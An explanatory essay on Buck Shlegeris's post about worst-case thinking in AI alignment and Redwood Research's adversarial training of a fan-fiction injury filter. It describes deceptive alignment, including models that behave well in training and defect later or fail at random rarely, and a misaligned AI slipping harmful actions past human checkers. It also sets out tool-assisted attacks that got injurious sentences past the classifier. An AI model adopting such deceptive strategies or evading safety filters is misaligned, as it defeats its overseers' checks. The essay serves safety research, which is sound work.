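# Buck Shlegeris's "Worst-case thinking in AI alignment" and Redwood Research's high-reliability project

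## Redwood Research's attempt to build a text filter that never fails

"Worst-case thinking in AI alignment" is a short post that Buck Shlegeris published in December 2021, when he was chief technology officer of Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what the people who build and run them intend. Worst-case thinking means reasoning or planning on the assumption that some part of a situation goes as badly as it can, and the post separates six reasons for doing it. At the time, Redwood was trying to build a text filter that would never let through a sentence in which someone suffers an injury, and it justified that project in worst-case terms too. (The post never mentions the filter. A commenter made the connection, and Redwood's own documents support it.)

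### Why a good average is not enough

Engineers usually test a machine-learning system on examples they held back from its training. As DeepMind (2019) pointed out, this measures average performance, and worst-case performance needs separate work. Good average performance is enough for a lot of software. A translation program that garbles one sentence in a thousand is still useful.

Paul Christiano, who ran a small theory group called the Alignment Research Center, tried to specify when good average performance is enough. His post *low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Developers can then keep collecting data on the system's behavior and retraining it, and the harm it does before each correction stays small. His formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, within a constant multiple of ρ·k·√T,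 where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the delay (in decisions) before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. But the bound is useful only if ρ·k is small compared with everything at stake, which it isn't when a single decision can cause an irreversible catastrophe.

The fear is that a system with that kind of power will behave well only while it is in training. In one version of this, which researchers call deceptive alignment, the model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, said in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that he thinks most of the existential risk from AI comes from deceptive alignment.

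In Filan's (2022) podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led Redwood's filter project, described two ways such a model could get past its training. It could wait for a striking change in its inputs that makes it obvious that training is over. Or, if it can't tell training from use, it could misbehave at random, rarely enough that it probably never does so in training but often enough that it probably does at some point in the much longer period of use.

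To illustrate the random strategy with invented numbers, suppose a model misbehaves on one input in ten million. Over a million training examples, it has roughly a 10 percent chance of ever misbehaving. Over a hundred million uses, it would fail ten times on average, and the chance of no failures is about 1 in 22,000. Yet it behaves correctly on 99.99999 percent of inputs. People in the field count this in "nines", so 90 percent is one nine, 99.9 percent is three, and this model has seven. That would be an excellent score on almost any machine-learning benchmark, but over a hundred million uses the model is still almost certain to cause a disaster.

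In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) named the opposite standard "high-stakes reliability", which means avoiding even one catastrophic failure while a system is in use. In their formal setting, a system turns inputs x into outputs y, a score r(x, y) measures ordinary quality, and a yes-or-no test c(x, y) identifies catastrophes. Developers want the expected value of r to stay high over typical inputs, and c to be "no" on every input the system will ever meet, typical or not. Because c is slow or expensive, perhaps requiring careful human judgment, they can run it during training but not on everything the system does afterwards.

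*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that heavily penalizing a model in training whenever it causes a catastrophe gives a guarantee that holds only on average, and only as long as the inputs in use resemble those in training. Training doesn't penalize the model for what it would do in situations that never came up.

Adversarial training is meant to fill this gap. A person, a program, or a person using a program searches for inputs on which the model fails, called adversarial examples, and the developers then train the model on them. With a deceptive model, the developers hope to fake the situations in which it would turn on its operators, and so catch it where it can do no real harm. This works only if they can recognise bad behaviour, a large separate problem that the Redwood project set aside.

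The technique was standard in machine learning long before 2021. Academic researchers mostly used it to make image classifiers withstand changes too small for a person to notice. Ziegler told Filan that robustness of around 50 percent might be typical in that work. Redwood wanted to let the adversary use any text and still aim for many nines of reliability.

Even a very good adversary can't always produce the inputs that make a model fail. Filan cites an example from Redwood's paper, a model that misbehaves whenever SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turns its input into a number beginning with 80 zero bits. An adversary who inspected the model might discover this rule and still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. The proposed remedy, relaxed adversarial training, lets the adversary describe a dangerous input without producing it. In 2021 this was mostly theory, and Redwood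 chose to begin with ordinary adversarial training.

### The plan of August 2021

Redwood was a few months old. Shlegeris had earlier worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups concerned with dangers from advanced AI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He later recalled in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded with Greenblatt, that Redwood grew out of another project, which he and some others abandoned in mid-2021 to run experiments on AI systems, and that the filter was their first project after the change. In a public Q&A that October, Redwood said it had ten staff. Nate Thomas was chief executive and Bill Zito chief operating officer. The board consisted of Thomas, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

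Redwood began the project at the start of August, at Christiano's suggestion. Shlegeris set out the plan in a September post, *Redwood Research's current project*. The team would modify a language model that writes fan fiction (amateur stories about existing characters) so that it never continued a passage by describing an injury. An injury was a convenient stand-in for a catastrophe because ordinary people can recognise an injury, but nobody can write a formal definition of one that a computer could check.

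The plan had two steps. The first was to train an injury classifier, a model that reads a passage and a proposed next sentence and estimates how likely a person would be to say that the sentence involves an injury. To get training data, Redwood hired contractors to label sentences written by a language model, mostly continuations of passages that looked likely to turn violent. The language model then proposes a sentence and the classifier scores it. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and draws another, until one passes. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and it removes the rejected sentences without changing the relative odds of the accepted ones. The goal of this step was a classifier so good that nobody could find a passage for which the filtered generator had a noticeable chance of producing an injury.

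Generating proposals until the classifier accepts one is slow. If it accepts one in five, the system has to generate and classify five proposals on average for each sentence it delivers. As a follow-up, Redwood planned to train a single generator to write like the filtered one without needing the filter, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. Shlegeris expected progress on this step to be much easier to measure, since checking a sentence with a classifier takes far less effort than showing it to a person.

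A filter can achieve perfect safety by rejecting everything, or by allowing only sentences in which nothing happens. To rule that out, Redwood added a quality condition that human raters should prefer the filtered generator's continuation to the original generator's about half the time.

This condition was weaker than it sounds, because most fiction isn't fight scenes. Fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to lead to an injury, so the filtered and original generators will usually do equally well on a random excerpt. A filter could ruin every fight scene in the collection while barely changing the average. Testing only on passages where the original story went on to describe an injury would make the task much harder. Shlegeris raised the problem himself but hadn't settled which set of passages was right.

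He also made an exemption. Redwood would not count a missed injury as a failure if the generator itself had not understood that anyone was hurt. His example was a battle in which a group of priests aim their deadly spells at a character called Fil. The continuation reads: "A few did. And they were successful." A human reader will guess that this is bad news for Fil. When Shlegeris gave the whole passage to smaller language models and let them carry on the story, they wrote as though nothing had happened to him. (The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got it right.)

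The exemption existed because Redwood cared about AI systems that do harm on purpose, and a system can't intend a harm it doesn't understand. Shlegeris also gave a decent argument against it, which was that a cautious filter should reject anything it finds confusing, and that getting a classifier to reveal when it is confused would be a worthwhile project too. He also had no rule for deciding what a generator had "understood". Letting it continue the story gives some evidence, but it is unclear how often the later sentences must mention the wound.

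By 20 September the classifier was still missing injuries that no exemption covered. In one passage the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the classifier passed the continuation "It had the effect that you'd expect." The generator's wording did seem to reflect that someone had been shot. In another, a narrator runs across a room carrying a baby while a friend shouts a warning, and the classifier passed "I dropped my baby as I ran." Shlegeris called the failures "kind of bad" and invited readers to find worse ones. The team had done little more than ordinary training on labelled examples so far. Once it knew of no more failures, it planned to offer a bounty to anyone who could produce one.

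Finding the classifier's errors was going to get harder, for a reason that Shlegeris said had repeatedly tripped him up. Any method for spotting sentences that the classifier has probably misjudged can also be used to improve the classifier. For example, if a second model often detects injuries that the main one misses, Redwood could have people label the cases where the two disagree, but it could also run both models and reject anything that either one flags. Each method therefore stops finding new errors once the team has built it into the filter, leaving only errors that no available method detects.

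### Why a story filter, and why "never"

The case for the project rested on an analogy with a much more powerful system that must never do a certain thing, such as kill everyone or deceive its creators. Suppose its developers have a slow check that they trust, such as a person examining each output closely or deliberating at length with AI assistants. They can't run the slow check on everything, so they use it to label examples and train a fast classifier to imitate it. The classifier may reject many harmless outputs, provided the system stays useful, but it must never pass a dangerous one. Finally, they train the system itself so that this caution is built in. In the fan fiction project, the contractors were the slow check, the injury classifier was the fast one, and the planned single generator was the system with the caution built in.

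Shlegeris described the project as a counterpart to an earlier OpenAI study that had used people's preferences to train a model to write better summaries. Redwood's project would aim to improve worst-case performance instead of average performance. He hoped that at every stage before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas), humanity would have techniques that could enforce "worst-case guarantees" on the strongest existing models. The techniques would have to change as the models did, so the work should start with the models of 2021. In the October session, Redwood Research compared this kind of repeated practice to fire drills.

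Redwood did not expect to use its 2021 methods on a dangerous system, and Shlegeris said he didn't think the process would carry over directly. He thought the project was worth doing because more ambitious techniques need a baseline. Machine-learning papers often report that a new method beats an old one when the old one, applied carefully, would have done just as well. Redwood wanted to know how well plain adversarial training could work before it tried those more ambitious techniques.

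It was less clear how literally to take "never". In September Shlegeris was unsure how many nines of reliability to aim for, and suggested that the right number might be whatever forced the team to do something new. That is a sensible target for a research project, but it doesn't establish how many nines would make a powerful system safe. A year later Redwood Research described the original aim as a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury.

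Christiano set a bolder goal in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project* (November 2021). He wrote that the ideal was to miss no injuries at all, and that in practice people should think of 10 to 30 nines of reliability, far more than the four that would be impressive elsewhere. Ten nines means one failure in ten billion. To be 95 percent confident of that by sampling sentences at random, Redwood would have needed humans to label about thirty billion of them without finding an injury. Random testing therefore could never have shown success on Christiano's terms, and any real evidence would have had to come from capable adversaries who searched hard and found no failures.

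He didn't mind false alarms, because he thought most inputs were obviously safe and little would be lost by making a model overcautious about the riskiest ones. He also liked that the task was easy, because a model good enough to write stories should be able to detect when someone gets hurt in one. The hard part would be making it do so every time, and he expected that to be the hard part with dangerous systems too. At the top of the post, he disclosed that he had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, and said this might bias him towards both.

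He conceded one deep difference. When Redwood's model wrote an injury that got past the classifier, it did so by mistake, whereas a deceptively aligned model would be waiting for a chance to do something treacherous. This seems a serious objection. Ziegler and colleagues themselves expected accidental errors to become rarer as AI systems improve, and deliberate misbehaviour to become the greater worry, so Redwood was practising on the kind of failure that progress would tend to reduce anyway. The exemption for injuries the generator hadn't understood reduces this difference only a little, since a model can know that a character has been shot without planning to slip the shooting past a filter.

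Christiano thought the difference made the project about 2 times less useful, not 100 times, though he gave no calculation. His reasons were that the field was at an early stage, that the filter was in many respects an easy version of the long-term problem, and that human adversaries with machine-learning tools could supply some of the cunning the model lacked, and those tools would improve as the models did.

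## The December 2021 post: six reasons to assume the worst

Shlegeris published the post on 23 December 2021. The Sunday before, he had noticed that he was conflating two arguments that AI training will go badly. One depends on an opponent who looks for the worst outcome, and the other only on bad outcomes being common. He thought other alignment researchers often made the same mistake, and that people also mixed up several other reasons for assuming the worst. He listed six reasons and, for five of them, explained how someone relying on that reason should answer the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched.

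### A hostile search and a bad draw

Suppose a company has built a misaligned AI, and ten clever people check its proposed actions for hidden tricks. Shlegeris expected the AI to find something harmful that all ten would miss. It doesn't help if nearly all possible actions are harmless, because the AI isn't picking at random.

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, had explained in *Optimization Amplifies* why bad options are still a concern when they are only a small fraction of the total. A single random draw from a bell curve has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of landing more than four standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of a million draws will almost certainly land there.

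On this point Shlegeris mostly sided with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long urged alignment researchers to adopt what the computer-security expert Bruce Schneier called a "security mindset". Yudkowsky explained the idea in two fictional dialogues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In one of them, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, trying a billion random inputs a second won't hit one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program may still find one.

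When someone objects that the harmful action would be a very strange thing for an AI to do, Shlegeris agrees but still expects it, because a powerful search is selecting for actions like that. To change his mind, the objector would have to show that nothing is selecting for harm, that harmful actions don't exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find.

Shlegeris did limit the powers he assumed the adversary would have, though. Yudkowsky put more weight than he did on a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes superintelligent so fast that it might use unknown physics to escape from a disconnected computer while still in training. Shlegeris thought a misaligned model would probably wait. He expected developers to connect it to the internet early on to make money from it, and it could kill everyone then.

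Things can also go badly without an opponent, because most of the available outcomes are bad. Shlegeris's example was section 4.4 of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which Hubinger and colleagues argued that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. A robustly aligned model has the goal its developers trained for and keeps it in new situations. The problem arises because different goals can produce identical behavior. If pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, a model whose goal is light and a model whose goal is button presses will both press the button as often as they can.

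A model with one of the many wrong goals may turn deceptive once it works out what its developers reward and that they will modify it if it scores badly. Training then puts little pressure on the wrong goal, so it stays in place. Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis speculative, but noted that training that favors fast models would count against deceptive ones, because a deceptive model has to use computation to look for chances to defect.

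In this story, SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training) finds a misaligned model even without a bias toward such models, because most of the models it could find are misaligned. If half of them were aligned, Shlegeris wrote, humanity would have a 50 percent chance of surviving. Someone who relies on this reason thinks the scenario is likely, so they shouldn't concede that it is far-fetched. The argument should be about how common misaligned models are.

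The two arguments can lead to very different estimates of risk. Suppose 50 of 100 candidate models are misaligned, and the developers have a test that blocks 90 percent of the ways a misaligned model could pass. All 50 aligned models pass. If each misaligned model tries one way at random, 45 fail and 5 pass, so 5 of the 55 models that pass are misaligned, or about 9 percent. But if each can find a way that the test doesn't block, all 50 pass and the risk is still 50 percent. Improving the test to block 99 percent of the ways would cut the first figure to about 1 percent but leave the second at 50 percent.

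In intermediate cases, a misaligned model can consider several independent ways of passing and use any that works. With five ways, it will pass 41 percent of the time, which puts the risk among models that pass at 29 percent. With twenty ways, the risk is 47 percent. One commenter objected to equating the security mindset with worst-case thinking, and said it means assigning realistic probabilities while remembering that an intelligent agent may turn up and make unlikely things happen. That seems to describe these intermediate cases better than worst-case thinking does.

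Shlegeris argued that the AI may search like this but SGD does not. If a misaligned AI is trying to get through training, blocking only some of its strategies achieves very little. But the danger from a rare kind of model that could fool every test depends on how likely SGD is to produce one. If that chance is one in a thousand, so is the risk from the training run.

This is correct but incomplete, because SGD is still a search, even if it isn't a hostile one. Garrabrant stressed that any optimization, adversarial or not, distorts small probabilities. A commenter made a similar point about ordinary software, whose users don't want to break it but keep running into its corner cases because they want things from it. Hubinger and colleagues also warned that when a model misbehaves during training, the resulting update might leave its goal unchanged and improve its planning until it makes no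 more detectable mistakes. Developers who train on the results of their own test therefore need to know how common test-fooling models are after SGD has selected for passing it. Such models could be much more common than they were before.

Another commenter pointed out that people can run a dangerous search without meaning to. Suppose AI progress stalls, but companies keep doing training runs of roughly the same quality, each with a tiny chance of producing a model that can take over. The companies may well continue until a run produces such a model. If the chance is one in a thousand per run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such model in a thousand runs is 63 percent.

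### Solving the hardest version

The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Although they didn't believe someone was always listening, they assumed it because the assumption was simple and because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. If no such method had existed, they would at least have learned that people needed some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

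Shlegeris saw the same motive in alignment research. People look for competitive alignment methods, which a developer could use and still keep up with rivals who don't, even if they expect governments and companies to achieve some useful coordination. Researchers designing schemes for relaxed adversarial training assume that they will have no interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a model. They expect to have some but don't want to rely on them. If someone calls such an assumption far-fetched, the answer is to admit that the situation it describes is surprisingly bad and try to solve the problem anyway, since a solution would probably work however the facts turn out. Shlegeris added the condition that nobody had yet convinced him his pessimistic assumptions made the problem impossible.

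Yudkowsky's first dialogue relies on this reasoning as well as on the fear of an adversary. An ordinary paranoid programmer hides the password file more carefully. Someone with the full security mindset stores only a one-way scramble of each password, so that a thief who reads the file still can't log in. The system's security then no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Similarly, Yudkowsky wanted AI developers to build an AI that suspends itself after a set amount of self-improvement until a programmer approves, rather than try to guess how fast it could improve overnight. If the suspension works as intended, it is safe at any speed of improvement.

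Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had once defended worst-case analysis in an argument with Yudkowsky, saying that it lets programmers build software from separate parts. If a component works only when its inputs follow a certain statistical pattern, every component that feeds it has to preserve that pattern, and nobody can check this by looking at a single input. A component that works on any input avoids this requirement.

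Another commenter thought the worst case was also "radically easier to think about", and the second-simplest assumption after assuming that the problem never comes up. Mathematicians often prove worst-case bounds long before they can prove anything about the average case. Steinhardt replied that this depends on the field, and that worst-case problems in machine learning are usually impossible because of the no free lunch theorem. Roughly, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible pattern in the data. A learner has to assume that new cases resemble old ones in some way, and in the worst case that assumption is false.

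One reply was that the theorem makes such problems too easy. If every method has the same terrible worst case, then brute-force search is already as good as anything, and by that standard the problem is solved. Steinhardt answered that people need a result they can accept, and the best available worst case will usually be unacceptable. Let f(θ, x) be how well a design θ performs in situation x. Then

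min over x of f(θ, x) ≤ average over x of f(θ, x),

because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. If developers need a score of at least 0.9, any design that reaches 0.9 in the worst situation also reaches it on average. The reverse doesn't hold. A design that scores 1 in 99 equally likely situations and 0 in the hundredth averages 0.99, and its worst case is 0. The other commenter agreed that finding the best possible worst case is usually easier than finding the best possible average, while reaching an acceptable worst case is harder than reaching an acceptable average.

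Alignment researchers need the acceptable result, so the thread mostly supports Steinhardt's view, though it leaves room for narrower goals. Another commenter noted that nobody can promise accurate predictions in every possible world, but that it makes sense to aim for low regret in the worst case, which means doing nearly as well as the best of a set of alternatives would have done. The commenter hoped that getting a robot not to deliberately murder its owner was a goal of this kind, though whether anyone could achieve it was still unknown.

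Steinhardt didn't reject worst-case assumptions altogether. He said that his whole doctoral thesis was about them, and recommended making them about one part of a problem at a time. His example was *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016), which estimates how often a model errs on new data without knowing any of the right answers. The method assumes that each input splits into three parts that are statistically independent once the right answer is fixed, but otherwise allows the new data to differ from the training data in almost any way. The more often predictions from the three parts agree, the more accurate the model probably is. Steinhardt said in the thread that even this one assumption was not really reasonable, and that the method had proved far too brittle in practice.

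Steinhardt brought up Redwood's filter, which the post doesn't mention. He expected most worst-case assumptions to make a problem impossible, which is the condition Shlegeris had attached to his answer. Applying this to the injury project, he predicted that making a language model fully robust to adversaries was impossible with the techniques then within reach, and that even a fairly restricted adversary would be impossible to defend against while keeping good accuracy on ordinary test data. He was "still pretty excited" about the project because he thought Redwood would learn interesting things by trying. He had worked on a competition to build image classifiers that withstand unrestricted adversarial examples, and though he had "totally failed", he still considered the work worthwhile. He also wasn't sure that he and Shlegeris disagreed much.

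### Working where effort counts

A person can expect things to go well and still spend all their time on scenarios in which they don't. Shlegeris supposed that humanity's chance of success, p, is a logistic function of x, the amount of alignment progress minus the difficulty of the problem:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The slope of this curve measures how much a little more progress raises the chance of success. Differentiating gives e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))², which equals p(1 − p) because 1 − p = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 1 percent or 99 percent, so the same research does about 25 times as much good when the odds are even as when success is very unlikely or almost certain.

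The probability of each world matters too. Suppose someone puts 80 percent on an easy world with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and 20 percent on a hard world with a 50 percent chance. Their overall P(doom), the probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe for humanity, is about 11 percent. Multiplying each world's probability by its slope gives 0.008 for the easy world and 0.05 for the hard one, so effort aimed at the hard world is worth about six times as much, even though that world is only a quarter as likely. Shlegeris thought this was basically why many prominent alignment researchers with a P(doom) well below 50 percent worked on scenarios they considered surprisingly bad. If someone calls these scenarios far-fetched, the researchers' answer is that they agree, and that they can make the biggest difference in these situations.

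By the same reasoning, people whose P(doom) is above 50 percent should work on worlds that are better than they expect. Shlegeris took this from Yudkowsky's second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, the security professional declines to help a careless company that is building drones to trade goods. She puts the odds against its drones being secure at 1,000,000 to 1. Her tactful advice might lower those odds to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0 percent. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a project's chance of success from 15 percent to 47 percent, and she would consider a project like that worth helping.

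Steinhardt liked the illustration but didn't think it showed that worlds with a 50 percent chance of doom were the best ones to work on. If everyone else is working on those and nobody is working on worlds with a 90 percent chance, a newcomer should probably choose the 90 percent worlds. The problem may also be more tractable in worlds where the chance of doom is only 10 percent. The slope is 0.09 at either 10 or 90 percent, so a researcher who would make about 2.8 times as much progress there as in the 50 percent worlds has no reason to prefer the 50 percent worlds. A difference of that size seems plausible in a field with few people. Steinhardt added that many ideas and skills are useful in every world, which favors working on neglected problems that look solvable and matter in all of them.

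Another commenter said that the calculation counts all failures as equally bad. Because some would be far worse than others, this person prioritized the worst outcomes from AI, even where extra work would change the odds less. With that change, the argument can favor very bad scenarios whatever a person's P(doom).

### Many small risks, and plans that go wrong

Shlegeris didn't think it likely that a terrorist would join the people labeling an AI's training data and poison it. But he guessed that about 100 other scenarios were as plausible as that one. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Preventing any single one would lower the total by only 0.3 percentage points, and preventing half of them would bring it down to 22 percent. Shlegeris thought it was probably worth some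 people's time to try to prevent them all. If someone objected that a particular scenario probably wouldn't happen, those people would agree and say that preventing it was still a good idea.

The calculation depends heavily on independence. If the same fault caused all 100, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5 percent. On the other hand, one commenter thought Shlegeris had picked an unusually unlikely version of his example. The commenter said a disgruntled employee, a foreign government, a software bug or an intern's mistake could also corrupt the data, and that all of these had happened to important software projects. Another commenter had worked at a mortgage startup whose app depended on a dozen outside services. Each service worked at least 95 percent of the time, but the app was down very often. If each had worked exactly 95 percent of the time and failed independently, all twelve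 would have worked at once only 54 percent of the time.

Shlegeris called this kind of thinking "Murphyjitsu", after a planning exercise from the Center for Applied Rationality. The planner imagines that the plan has already failed. If the failure would be shocking, the plan is ready. Otherwise the planner identifies the most likely cause, guards against it and repeats the exercise. *Murphyjitsu*, the center's own account, reports strong anecdotal support for the exercise but no formal research on it as a whole.

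The center designed the exercise partly to counter the planning fallacy, people's habit of expecting their own plans to go better than similar plans usually do. The planning fallacy is also the sixth reason on Shlegeris's list. He credited this reason to Ryan Greenblatt and gave it one sentence, with no example and no answer to the objector. It justifies a much smaller adjustment than assuming the worst. If a team puts its chance of success at 80 percent, and half of comparable projects have succeeded, the team should move its estimate towards 50 percent rather than plan as though failure were certain.

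### What to believe and what to work on

Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris thanked for her comments on the post, proposed reducing the list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on the cases in which they do, whatever their probability. Hostile search, a space full of bad outcomes, and the planning fallacy bear on the first question, since each is a reason to think the bad outcome more likely. The cryptographers' reason and the argument from marginal impact bear only on the second. A researcher can spend years on a scenario that they think has a 5 percent chance of happening, so choosing to work on it does not imply that they expect it.

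The argument from many small risks is relevant to both questions. Someone who accepts the figures above should believe that there is a 39 percent chance that something on the list will cause a catastrophe, and that any single item, such as the poisoned data, almost certainly won't.

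## What the injury classifier achieved and where it failed

Redwood first reported its results in May 2022. On randomly chosen story passages, the filtered generator wrote an injury roughly once in 30,000 to 50,000 sentences. The filter did much worse when people looked for failures. Using a tool Redwood built for them, contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to write an injury that the final version of the classifier accepted.

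### Training and attacking the classifier

Ziegler and colleagues made the generator by further training GPT-Neo, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, on fan fiction. For the classifier they used DeBERTa, a model about a ninth of that size. It judged "snippets", each consisting of three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth. The team told its labelers to count as an injury anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected.

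The team used handwritten rules to find passages likely to turn violent. One rule picked out the word "sliced" when a weapon such as a sword appeared nearby and no food such as bread did. This gave the team 166,210 labeled snippets for training, about 10 percent of which were injurious. The team trained a baseline classifier on these snippets alone and then attacked it in three rounds.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it described an injury and the score was below 5 percent. They produced 1,492 training examples, but labelers found an injury in only 46 percent of them. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted.

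The third round produced 4,904 tool-assisted rewrites. Each contractor started from a violent snippet. When they clicked on a word, the software listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's score. It also highlighted the words that affected the score most. In one session, 23 minutes of substitutions and manual edits lowered the score of a snippet about searching through more than a hundred bodies from 67 percent to 0.2 percent.

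After each round, the team trained a new classifier, replacing some of the ordinary snippets in the training data with an equal number of adversarial ones. All four classifiers therefore learned from the same number of examples, so any difference between them should come from the kind of data, not the amount.

The team also tried to automate the adversary by rewarding a language model for writing snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the snippet was harmless and one classifier had rejected it by mistake. The snippets also became too similar to one another to be very useful.

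### Results on random stories

A filter's safety depends heavily on its threshold. Ziegler and colleagues looked for the strictest threshold that did little damage to the stories' quality. They required 95 percent confidence that raters would prefer the filtered generator's sentence to the unfiltered one's at least 48 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality. The resulting thresholds were all close to 0.2 percent, so the filter rejected any sentence that the classifier rated as having more than about a 1-in-500 chance of being injurious.

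At that setting, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this hardly affected raters' preferences. On 5,000 new prompts, raters preferred the filtered sentence about 49 percent of the time, with ties counting as half.

This task probably made it unusually easy to filter heavily without lowering the quality of the writing. Ziegler agreed with Filan, who interviewed him in August 2022, that a story can continue in many equally good ways, so a filter can reject many of them with little loss of quality. He expected equally cautious filtering to reduce quality more on tasks with fewer good answers. The raters also judged only one sentence at a time, and Ziegler suspected that a longer filtered story would become boring.

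Redwood also mistakenly trained the generator on only the first part of an alphabetical archive, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were heavily overrepresented. Ziegler said the random test might therefore cover too narrow a range of injuries, and that a poor generator could have made the quality standard easier to meet.

To measure reliability, the team collected 100,033 random snippets without selecting for violence. Labelers found injuries in 2,447 of them, or 2.4 percent. The baseline classifier and the classifier trained on all three kinds of attack each missed two of these.

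These counts don't directly give the failure rate of the filtered generator. If the classifier rejects most continuations of a violent passage, the system has to draw many sentences before it can deliver one, and each draw is another chance for an injury to get through. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each snippet a weight

w = 1/a,

where a is the share of the generator's continuations of that passage that the classifier accepts. A passage for which it accepts one continuation in five gets a weight of 5. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the missed injuries divided by the total weight of the accepted snippets.

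By this estimate, filtering with the baseline classifier, which relied on ordinary training and a very strict threshold, cut the rate of injuries about 800-fold, from 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent. Three rounds of adversarial training brought it to 0.002 percent, but the 95 percent intervals were 0 to 0.007 percent without that training and 0 to 0.0056 percent with it, so the difference could easily be chance. Ziegler told Filan that the lack of a measurable improvement was not very surprising in hindsight, because the adversarial examples looked quite different from random stories.

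The final classifier's two misses were mild. In one, a character tells Logan that he didn't look so good the last time they met, which could mean he had been hurt, ill or drunk. In the other, someone is told he is better off just remembering his past life, which implies an earlier death.

### Why more sampling would not have settled it

Even a perfect score on this test would have been weak evidence for the reliability that Redwood originally wanted. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent samples contain no failures is

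(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n samples is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is ln 20, or about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n samples without a failure is therefore roughly 3/n. For 100,033 samples, that is 0.003 percent, or between four and five nines of reliability. With two failures in the sample, the bound rises to about 0.006 percent.

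Showing Christiano's ten nines would take thirty billion labels by the same formula. Redwood estimated that labeling 30,000 snippets cost about $10,000, so thirty billion labels would cost around $10 billion at that rate.

The labels would have to improve as well. The first two labelers disagreed on 391 of the random snippets, nearly 200 times the number of injuries the final classifier missed. A third person settled each disagreement, but the failures are so rare that even a few labeling errors could outnumber them.

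### Results under attack

Attacks find failures much faster than random sampling does, and they test for a different danger. Ziegler told Filan that random sampling loosely corresponds to checking for a deceptive model that misbehaves rarely and unpredictably, while the attacks correspond to checking for one that waits for an unusual situation.

In the version of their paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Ziegler and colleagues timed how long contractors took to find a failure with and without the rewriting tool. The table gives the averages in minutes, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

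| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors took to find adversarial examples, both with and without the tool. The tool made them about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline classifier and 1.7 times as fast against the final one. In May, before running this comparison, the team had loosely estimated a tenfold speedup from the tool. It still suspected that the benefit was larger for blatant injuries, but hadn't measured that.

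Other evidence also suggested that the training had helped. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final classifier usually worked on the earlier ones too, which suggests that training fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed less serious. A researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had beaten, and gave somewhat lower ratings to attacks on the later classifiers. The worst of the ten against the baseline described someone losing a hand, while the worst against the final classifier described a woman in the afterlife with her father smiling at her.

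But doubling the time an attacker needs is a small gain if the goal is a filter that nobody can beat. Starting from 13 minutes, that time would have to double about thirteen times to reach a working year, and Redwood had doubled it once. Later doublings might also be harder than the first.

The apparent drop in severity also depended on who was attacking. One of Redwood's researchers used the tool for about an hour and got the filter to accept a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, the chief executive, found a similar failure in about 40 minutes. In his example, a couple are quietly enjoying a garden. In the next sentence, the man snaps out a list of phrases about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying before his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10 percent chance of being injurious, so the filter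 would have let it through.

The generator would be very unlikely to write that sentence by itself. Redwood let attackers write anything because a deceptive generator could write anything too. Ziegler told Filan that the attacker should pretend to be a generator trying to sneak something past the filter. By that standard, Thomas's example is a real failure, and much more worrying than the ambiguous sentences in the random test.

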